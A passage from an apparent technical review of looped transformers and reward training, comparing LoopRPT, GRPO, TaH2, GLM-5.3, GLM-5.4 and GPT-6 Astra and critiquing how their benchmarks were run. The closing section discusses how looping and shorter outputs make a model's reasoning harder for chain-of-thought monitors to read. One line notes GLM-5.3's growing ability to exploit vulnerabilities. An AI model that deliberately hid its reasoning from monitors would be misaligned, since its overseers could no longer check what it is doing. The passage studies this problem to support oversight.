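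For exploration, Tang and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the vectors and run the loops several times for each selected token. The noise changes the exit gate's probabilities, which the software uses to sample a loop to stop after. A policy gradient makes choices with above-average rewards more likely. A separate term trains the model to predict the true token after every loop, with more weight on loops that earn high rewards or where the model is likely to stop.

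LoopRPT therefore reinforces the choice of when to stop. Its policy gradient uses the probability of the exit loop, not of the noisy vector, although the gradient passes back from the gate into the vectors. Most of the improvement in the vectors probably comes from the weighted prediction term, a form of ordinary next-token training. Experiments that removed parts of the method support this. On hard tokens, the smaller model's accuracy was 34.8% with the full method and hardly changed without the noise. It fell to 34.2% without the policy gradient and the penalty for drift from the teacher, and to 33.8% without the weighted prediction term and a term that keeps the exit choices varied.

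The full method improved accuracy while using fewer loops. For the 2.6-billion-parameter model, accuracy on easy tokens rose from 74.5% to 76.1% as the average number of loops fell from 3.24 to 2.05. On hard tokens, accuracy rose from 34.4% to 37.2% as the average number of loops fell from 3.51 to 2.28. Predictions after the first and second loops improved most, so training changed the model's vectors as well as making it stop earlier.

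Tang and colleagues also trained Ouro with plain next-token prediction and with GRPO, using the same data and number of steps:

| Ouro 2.6B | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 81.8% | 43.0% |
| Plain prediction | 82.4% | 43.2% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 18.0% |
| LoopRPT | 85.4% | 43.5% |

The LoopRPT paper calls these comparisons compute-matched, but an equal number of steps does not mean equal computation, because LoopRPT runs the loops several times for each selected token. The smaller model's most striking gain, from 20.6% to 37.0% on MATH-500, also calls for caution. The same base model scored 71.7% on the full MATH set, which includes MATH-500, so its low score must be due in large part to how the team ran the test. On the full set, LoopRPT raised accuracy by 4.5 points.

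When the models had to answer GSM8K questions without writing out any steps, LoopRPT raised accuracy by 13.7 points for the smaller model and 26.0 points for the larger one. This was the larger model's biggest gain on any separate test. Because neither model could work through the problems in text, these gains are good evidence that training on single tokens improved the computation inside the loops.

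Tang and colleagues attribute GRPO's collapse to sparse rewards spread over several hidden steps. But Williams and Tureci's GRPO runs improved Ouro slightly, and *Beyond the Last Loop* reports that 100 GRPO steps raised the smaller model's average on five mathematics tests from 61.15% to 62.32%. Those runs also used loops and sparse rewards. One difference is that those runs started from models already fine-tuned to write long solutions, while Tang and colleagues started from base models. The starting point or the training settings may explain the collapse better than the loop does.

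### Loops and written reasoning together

Ouro writes a chain of thought as well as looping, so each token of its reasoning takes about four times as much computation as it would with one loop. An ordinary model could use the same computation to write a longer chain. *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers* (You, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared these two uses of computation. The study fine-tuned looped and ordinary versions of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the same written solutions, then measured their accuracy on AIME problems from 2024 to 2026 with different limits on output length.

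Each doubling of the computation used for an answer raised the ordinary model's accuracy by 1.79 points. A model with Ouro's design and two loops gained 2.12 points, or 2.27 with early exits. But both looped versions started with lower accuracy and remained less accurate than the ordinary model at equal computation. The second loop changed the loss by no more than 0.001 on 52% of tokens and noticeably raised it on another 22%.

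You et al. therefore developed TaH2, in which a small added network learns to decide after each loop whether to run another. During training, the software runs one loop past the point where this network would stop and checks whether the prediction improves, which shows whether stopping was right. With at most two loops, TaH2 used only 21% more computation per token than the ordinary model and gained 2.74 points per doubling. With the amount of computation at which the ordinary model levelled off at 12.0%, TaH2 reached 15.4%. Versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters also beat their ordinary counterparts, by an average of 3.2 and 2.4 points across a wider set of tests.

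More loops did not clearly shorten the responses. You et al. report the time per response and the tokens generated per second on AIME 2026. Multiplying them gives roughly 28,300 tokens per response for the ordinary model, 29,500 for a version that always loops twice and 27,000 for TaH2. Responses were limited to about 32,000 tokens, and many may have reached that limit, which would hide part of any difference. Outputs did become shorter in Williams and Tureci's experiments, but GRPO and RLTT used the same number of loops, so the difference came from the training objective.

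### Whether the gains add up

Testing whether the gains from reward training and looping add up requires comparing an ordinary model and a looped one, each with and without reward training. The gains add up if reward training raises both models' scores by the same amount. If it helps the looped model more, each method makes the other more effective. If it helps the looped model less, their gains partly overlap.

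No study appears to have compared all four at matched cost. Williams and Tureci come closest, because they also trained two ordinary Qwen3 models with GRPO on the same problems. These are the averages over five mathematics tests:

| Model | Before | After GRPO | After RLTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.9% | 27.2% | Not applicable |
| Qwen3-4B | 31.5% | 31.7% | Not applicable |
| Ouro 1.4B | 39.6% | 41.7% | 46.0% |
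| Ouro 2.6B | 38.8% | 42.5% | 51.2% |

GRPO raised Ouro's scores by 2 to 4 points and Qwen3's by only 0.2 or 0.3. Ouro's larger gains may not be due to looping, because the two families had different pretraining and fine-tuning, and the team used a learning rate 100 times higher for Qwen3. The larger Ouro also uses 2.63 times as much computation per token as Qwen3-4B. The short output limit distorts the comparison further. Qwen3-4B scored 3.3% on AIME 2024 here, compared with 61.3% in Zhu and colleagues' tests. The results still count against the idea that GRPO fails only on looped models, since the ordinary models gained even less.

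Other studies compare looped and ordinary models that are much more closely matched, but don't train them with reward. *Closing the Loop* (2026) trained both kinds on the same data. After mid-training, a looped model with 1.4 billion parameters scored 81.6% on GSM8K with three loops, compared with 69.1% for an ordinary model of the same size. An ordinary model with 3.9 billion parameters, which needs about as much computation as the looped model with three loops, scored 82.8% and did at least as well as the looped model on every test. The models trained by You and colleagues, who leave reinforcement learning to future work, also had only supervised fine-tuning.

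*There Is No Free Loop* (2026) describes controls that a full comparison could use. It pairs each looped model with an unlooped twin, and gives the twin either more training or a larger token budget to offset the loops' extra computation. Reward training would need similar controls, because it spends much of its computation on generating outputs. A model that runs all its layers four times can sample only about a quarter as many tokens as its unlooped twin with the same computation, so comparing them on equal numbers of samples would favour the looped model.

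## What recent frontier models show about each source

Most controlled experiments use models much smaller than the ones people use every day. Released models provide some evidence at larger scale, because developers sometimes change one factor and keep the others fixed. These comparisons are natural experiments at best, since nobody designed them to separate causes and developers choose which results to publish.

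| Models compared | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base and DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reward training | Network and pretraining |
| GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 | Post-training | Network and base model |
| GLM-5 and GLM-5.4 | Looping, continued training, image input and post-training | Original pretraining and approximate number of weights |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | Training, and possibly the network | Not public |

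The broadest comparison is an industry-wide index from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, which combines many benchmarks. The best score on the index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, and Epoch noted that this roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. The timing is weak evidence that reward on outputs caused the acceleration. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after the estimated turning point. Developers were also spending more on computation and improving their pretraining text, and a single change in the index's growth rate can't separate the effects of these causes.

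### Reward on an unchanged base model

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, provides the clearest of these comparisons. DeepSeek trained the base version of DeepSeek-V3 with GRPO, without first fine-tuning it on worked examples. A program rewarded correct answers and use of the required format. Average accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised the trained model's score to 86.7%.

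The network and pretraining were the same before and after, so reward training must have caused the rise. But the model also learned to write longer chains of thought, which grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, so each answer took far more computation. Length alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because when Zhang and colleagues used fixed rules to make a base model pause and check its work, its accuracy fell.

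R1-Zero's base model already solved 15.6% of AIME problems, which gave GRPO plenty of early successes to learn from. A rise in single-attempt accuracy can't show whether any problems became newly solvable, or where the base model first learned to check its work. The base model's pretraining text may have included solutions written by other models.

### More post-training on the same base

Z.ai's GLM-5.3, from August 2026, has the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a newsletter article, quotes the first sentence of Z.ai's announcement: "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3." Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives these scores on tests of using a computer's command line and writing software:

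| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | 81.0 | 88.2 |
| Terminal Bench 3.0 | 4.6 | 28.3 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 46.2 | 66.9 |

GLM-5.3 also scored 50% higher on Z.ai's own coding test and more than twice as high on tests of exploiting software vulnerabilities. As Z.ai scaled up post-training, the model's ability to exploit vulnerabilities developed faster than the company had expected.

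Neither looping nor new pretraining can explain these gains. GLM-5.2 usually failed on Terminal Bench 3.0 but sometimes succeeded, and GLM-5.3 raised the score sixfold. Zhang, Neubig and Yue found that reward added the most ability on problems of that kind. However, post-training includes more than reward. Z.ai could have added worked examples, solutions from stronger models or more reinforcement learning, and it did not say in its statement how much of the gain came from each. GLM-5.3 is therefore good evidence for post-training as a whole, but weaker evidence for reward than R1-Zero is.

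Z.ai also chose the tests and reported the scores itself. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis, an independent model evaluator, released a new version of its index in which tests that are private or have hidden answers make up 60% of the weight. According to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, GLM-5.3 scored 32, tied for the highest among models with published weights, while the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. On the previous version, the best open model trailed the leader by only 3 points. On the new one, the gap is 12 points even if Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights had not yet been released, is counted as open.

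Open models may have benefited from training on material similar to the public questions. But the new index also gives more weight to long practical tasks, which could widen the gap on its own. Measuring how much of the post-training gain carries over to private questions would require comparing GLM-5.3 with GLM-5.2 on the same index.

### GLM-5.4 runs 28 layers twice

Z.ai made GLM-5.4, announced on 23 November 2026, by continuing to train the pretrained GLM-5 with its middle 28 layers running twice. GLM-5 has 78 layers, so each token now goes through 106 layer applications, 36% more. The number of weights is still about 750 billion.

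DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâda ezber bozan mimari* describes three additions that make GLM-5.4's second pass practical. One adjusts how much the model updates each token's vector. Another limits the extra memory by having both passes share stored attention results for distant text, while the second pass keeps its own results only for a window of nearby text. The last applies to sparse attention, in which each position attends to only a selection of earlier ones, and lets the second pass reuse the first pass's selection. Nanbeige's developers had found that sharing stored results between passes made their model worse. Z.ai's compromise of sharing only some of them saves a lot of memory when the model reads up to a million tokens.

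Z.ai tested looping on a 30-billion-parameter model. According to OhmyNews' *카파시의 질문 "검색하는 AI는 아무것도 쌓지 않는다"*, looping raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 19.17% to 30.42% with about 10% more training computation, and outputs became 10% to 15% shorter. The AIME gain amounts to just over three of the test's 30 problems. Z.ai also reported a rise from 47.58% to 56.26% on GPQA Diamond.

The value of this comparison depends on whether the ordinary model received the same continued training as the looped one. *Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4* (2026), a Russian news article, calls the comparison controlled but does not specify what training the ordinary model received.

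The 10% figure is consistent with both models having trained on the same text, or with the looped model having trained on more. If the smaller model repeats the same share of its layers as GLM-5.4, training with the loop takes 36% more computation per token. With the same text, the looped model would then use 10% more computation in total if it ran the loop for the last 28% of the tokens. If the ordinary model instead stopped before the continued training, the extra 10% would cover about 7% more text with the loop running, and the gain would include the effect of that additional text.

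The GPQA result makes this a real concern. Smaller experiments found that looping does little for stored knowledge, whereas additional scientific text could raise GPQA scores directly. But many GPQA questions also require several steps of reasoning, so looping could account for some of the gain. OhmyNews quotes Z.ai as saying that memory tasks benefit from more parameters and reasoning tasks from more effective computation, which is consistent with the smaller experiments.

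Both AIME scores are also low for models of this size. Olmo 3.1 Think, with 32 billion parameters, scored 80.6% on the 2024 exam. Z.ai was therefore probably comparing models that had not been fully post-trained, and the advantage of looping might shrink after full post-training, as RLP's did.

### The comparison with much larger models

Z.ai claims that GLM-5.4 performs like models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. Looping can't explain all of this, because GLM-5.3, which has no loop, had already beaten Kimi K3 on many benchmarks with a third as many parameters, according to Interconnects.

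The scaling law that Schwethelm and colleagues fitted suggests a much smaller effect. With their exponent of 0.46, a second pass through 28 layers is equivalent to adding between 10 and 11 layers, which would make GLM-5 about 13% deeper. This is only a rough guide, because they trained small models from scratch and looping seems to help mixture-of-experts models like GLM-5.4 more, but 13% is still far less than tripling the model's size.

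*Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4* reports that when Z.ai announced GLM-5.4, it had not published full benchmark tables and there were no independent results. Z.ai also acknowledged that the model sometimes reasons and checks its work for too long, so the released model may not produce the shorter outputs seen in the 30-billion-parameter test. IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* reports that developers got API access on 2 December at the previous model's price.

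That access lets outsiders measure how good GLM-5.4 is, but to measure how much the loop contributes, they would need an unlooped version with the same continued training and post-training. Turning off the second pass in the released model would not be a fair substitute, because the model has learned to depend on it.

### Why Z.ai converted a model and Nanbeige did not

The Russian article also reports that Z.ai started from GLM-5 because looped models trained from scratch did worse than ordinary transformers with the same amount of computation. This agrees with Schwethelm and colleagues' experiments and doesn't conflict with *SMELT*, whose looped models had extra experts to make up for the lost weights.

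DonanımHaber reports a claim that a converted model did better than a looped model trained from scratch with the same computation. This conflicts with the experience of Nanbeige's developers, who got better results by training with loops from the start.

Differences in training length may explain much of the disagreement. McLeish and colleagues estimate that a looped model trained from scratch needs a long run to catch up with a converted one. Nanbeige4.2-3B is small enough that its developers could train it for 28 trillion tokens. Training a model of GLM-5's size for that long would take far more computation, and Z.ai already had a pretrained model to build on. Developers can also mean different things by "the same computation", depending on whether they count the original pretraining.

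The designs also differ in which layers they repeat. Nanbeige repeats its whole stack, so its last layer has to produce vectors that its first layer can use. Z.ai repeats only the middle layers of GLM-5, which do more similar work to one another, and the outer layers can largely keep their original roles. Converting a trained network this way should disturb it less than repeating the whole stack.

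### The reports about Astra's architecture

GPT-6 Astra is much weaker evidence about looping because OpenAI has not published its architecture. The Information reported shortly before the release that Astra used recurrent depth. About a week after the release, Raschka called this highly likely but stressed that OpenAI had not confirmed it. Kahn paraphrases OpenAI researchers as saying that the company limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, which comes close to acknowledging that Astra is looped. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not mention looping in the statement that Raschka quotes.

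Pachocki said that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If GPT-4 applied 100 layers to each token, Astra could apply up to 200, either by running 100 layers twice or by having 200 separate layers. Pachocki's limit rules out dozens of loops through most of a large network, but it allows a model with no loops.

Even if Astra uses loops, they may not have contributed much to its performance. Kahn writes that studies have found looped transformers can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. The experiments that held computation equal found nothing close to this. Even *SMELT* saved at most 18% of training computation over the range it tested. Raschka thinks Astra owes its performance mainly to better training methods and data.

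Output length is a poor way to detect a looped architecture. Astra uses fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to reach the same accuracy. This might be because it does more of its reasoning inside the network, but better models also often need fewer tokens because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. Raschka notes that GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model than Sol, uses about 80% more tokens for similar performance. He also points to the full-bandwidth transformer, which passes vectors from one token to the next. It wrote shorter solutions to MATH-500 problems as a base model, but this effect disappeared after instruction tuning.

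Claims that Anthropic's Claude Mythos is also a looped model are speculation.

### What Astra can do without writing its reasoning

A more direct way to study a model's internal computation is to make it answer without a chain of thought. Researchers tested Astra this way on 37 sets of problems, 31 of which call for a one-token answer. They summarised the results as a *time horizon*, which is how long a person takes on problems that the model solves half the time. They estimated Astra's horizon at between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 3 minutes on a similar collection of problems.

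This estimate depends heavily on an assumption about problems the researchers did not test. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the sets, so the data gave little indication of where its success rate would drop. A curve fitted to the actual one-token problems put the horizon at 2.5 hours, with no meaningful upper limit. The researchers then added ten imaginary sets of problems that would take people between 2 and 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, which lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes. Leaving out the sets Astra had mastered gave about 9 minutes.

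Critics objected that the imaginary failures could make the estimate much too low, because existing results suggest Astra might solve about half of any new problems that take people two to four hours. One critic said that Astra has no well-defined horizon, because its success does not fall steadily as problems get longer, but that any such horizon is probably above 8 minutes. The researchers replied that adding just three imaginary sets, at 32, 64 and 128 hours, would give a horizon of about an hour, with a 95% interval from 11 minutes to almost 6 hours.

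The scores on individual sets are easier to interpret:

| Problems answered without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of up to ten lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| GPQA Diamond | 64% | 89% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

Astra clearly does more without writing out its reasoning than GPT-5.5 does, although the improvement is uneven. Extra depth from looping should help with chains of lookups, since each lookup needs the result of the one before. But more separate layers or better shortcuts learned in training could produce the same gain, and the two models may differ in all these ways.

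When the researchers also added the numbers 1 to 500 to the prompt, Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics rose by another 12 points. Like the dots in the older experiment that Li and colleagues explained, these numbers let the network do more work in parallel without adding serial depth. Some of Astra's ability to answer without writing out its reasoning therefore seems to come from parallel work, which does not require a loop.

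### Reading a model's reasoning

A loop adds computation that people can't read, which is why the reports about Astra caused alarm. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the reports were true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. According to Kahn, Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, was more concerned that other companies would take the technique further. If Pachocki is right about Astra's depth, its opaque serial depth should be at most roughly double that of GPT-4. Pachocki does think chain-of-thought monitoring is becoming less reliable, but for reasons that don't depend on changes in architecture. According to Raschka's summary, OpenAI's system card for Astra reports that the model's reasoning is somewhat harder to monitor than Sol's, mostly because its written traces are shorter and less informative.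 Williams and Tureci's experiments showed that training can shorten a model's outputs without changing its architecture, so avoiding loops would not be enough to keep a model's reasoning readable.
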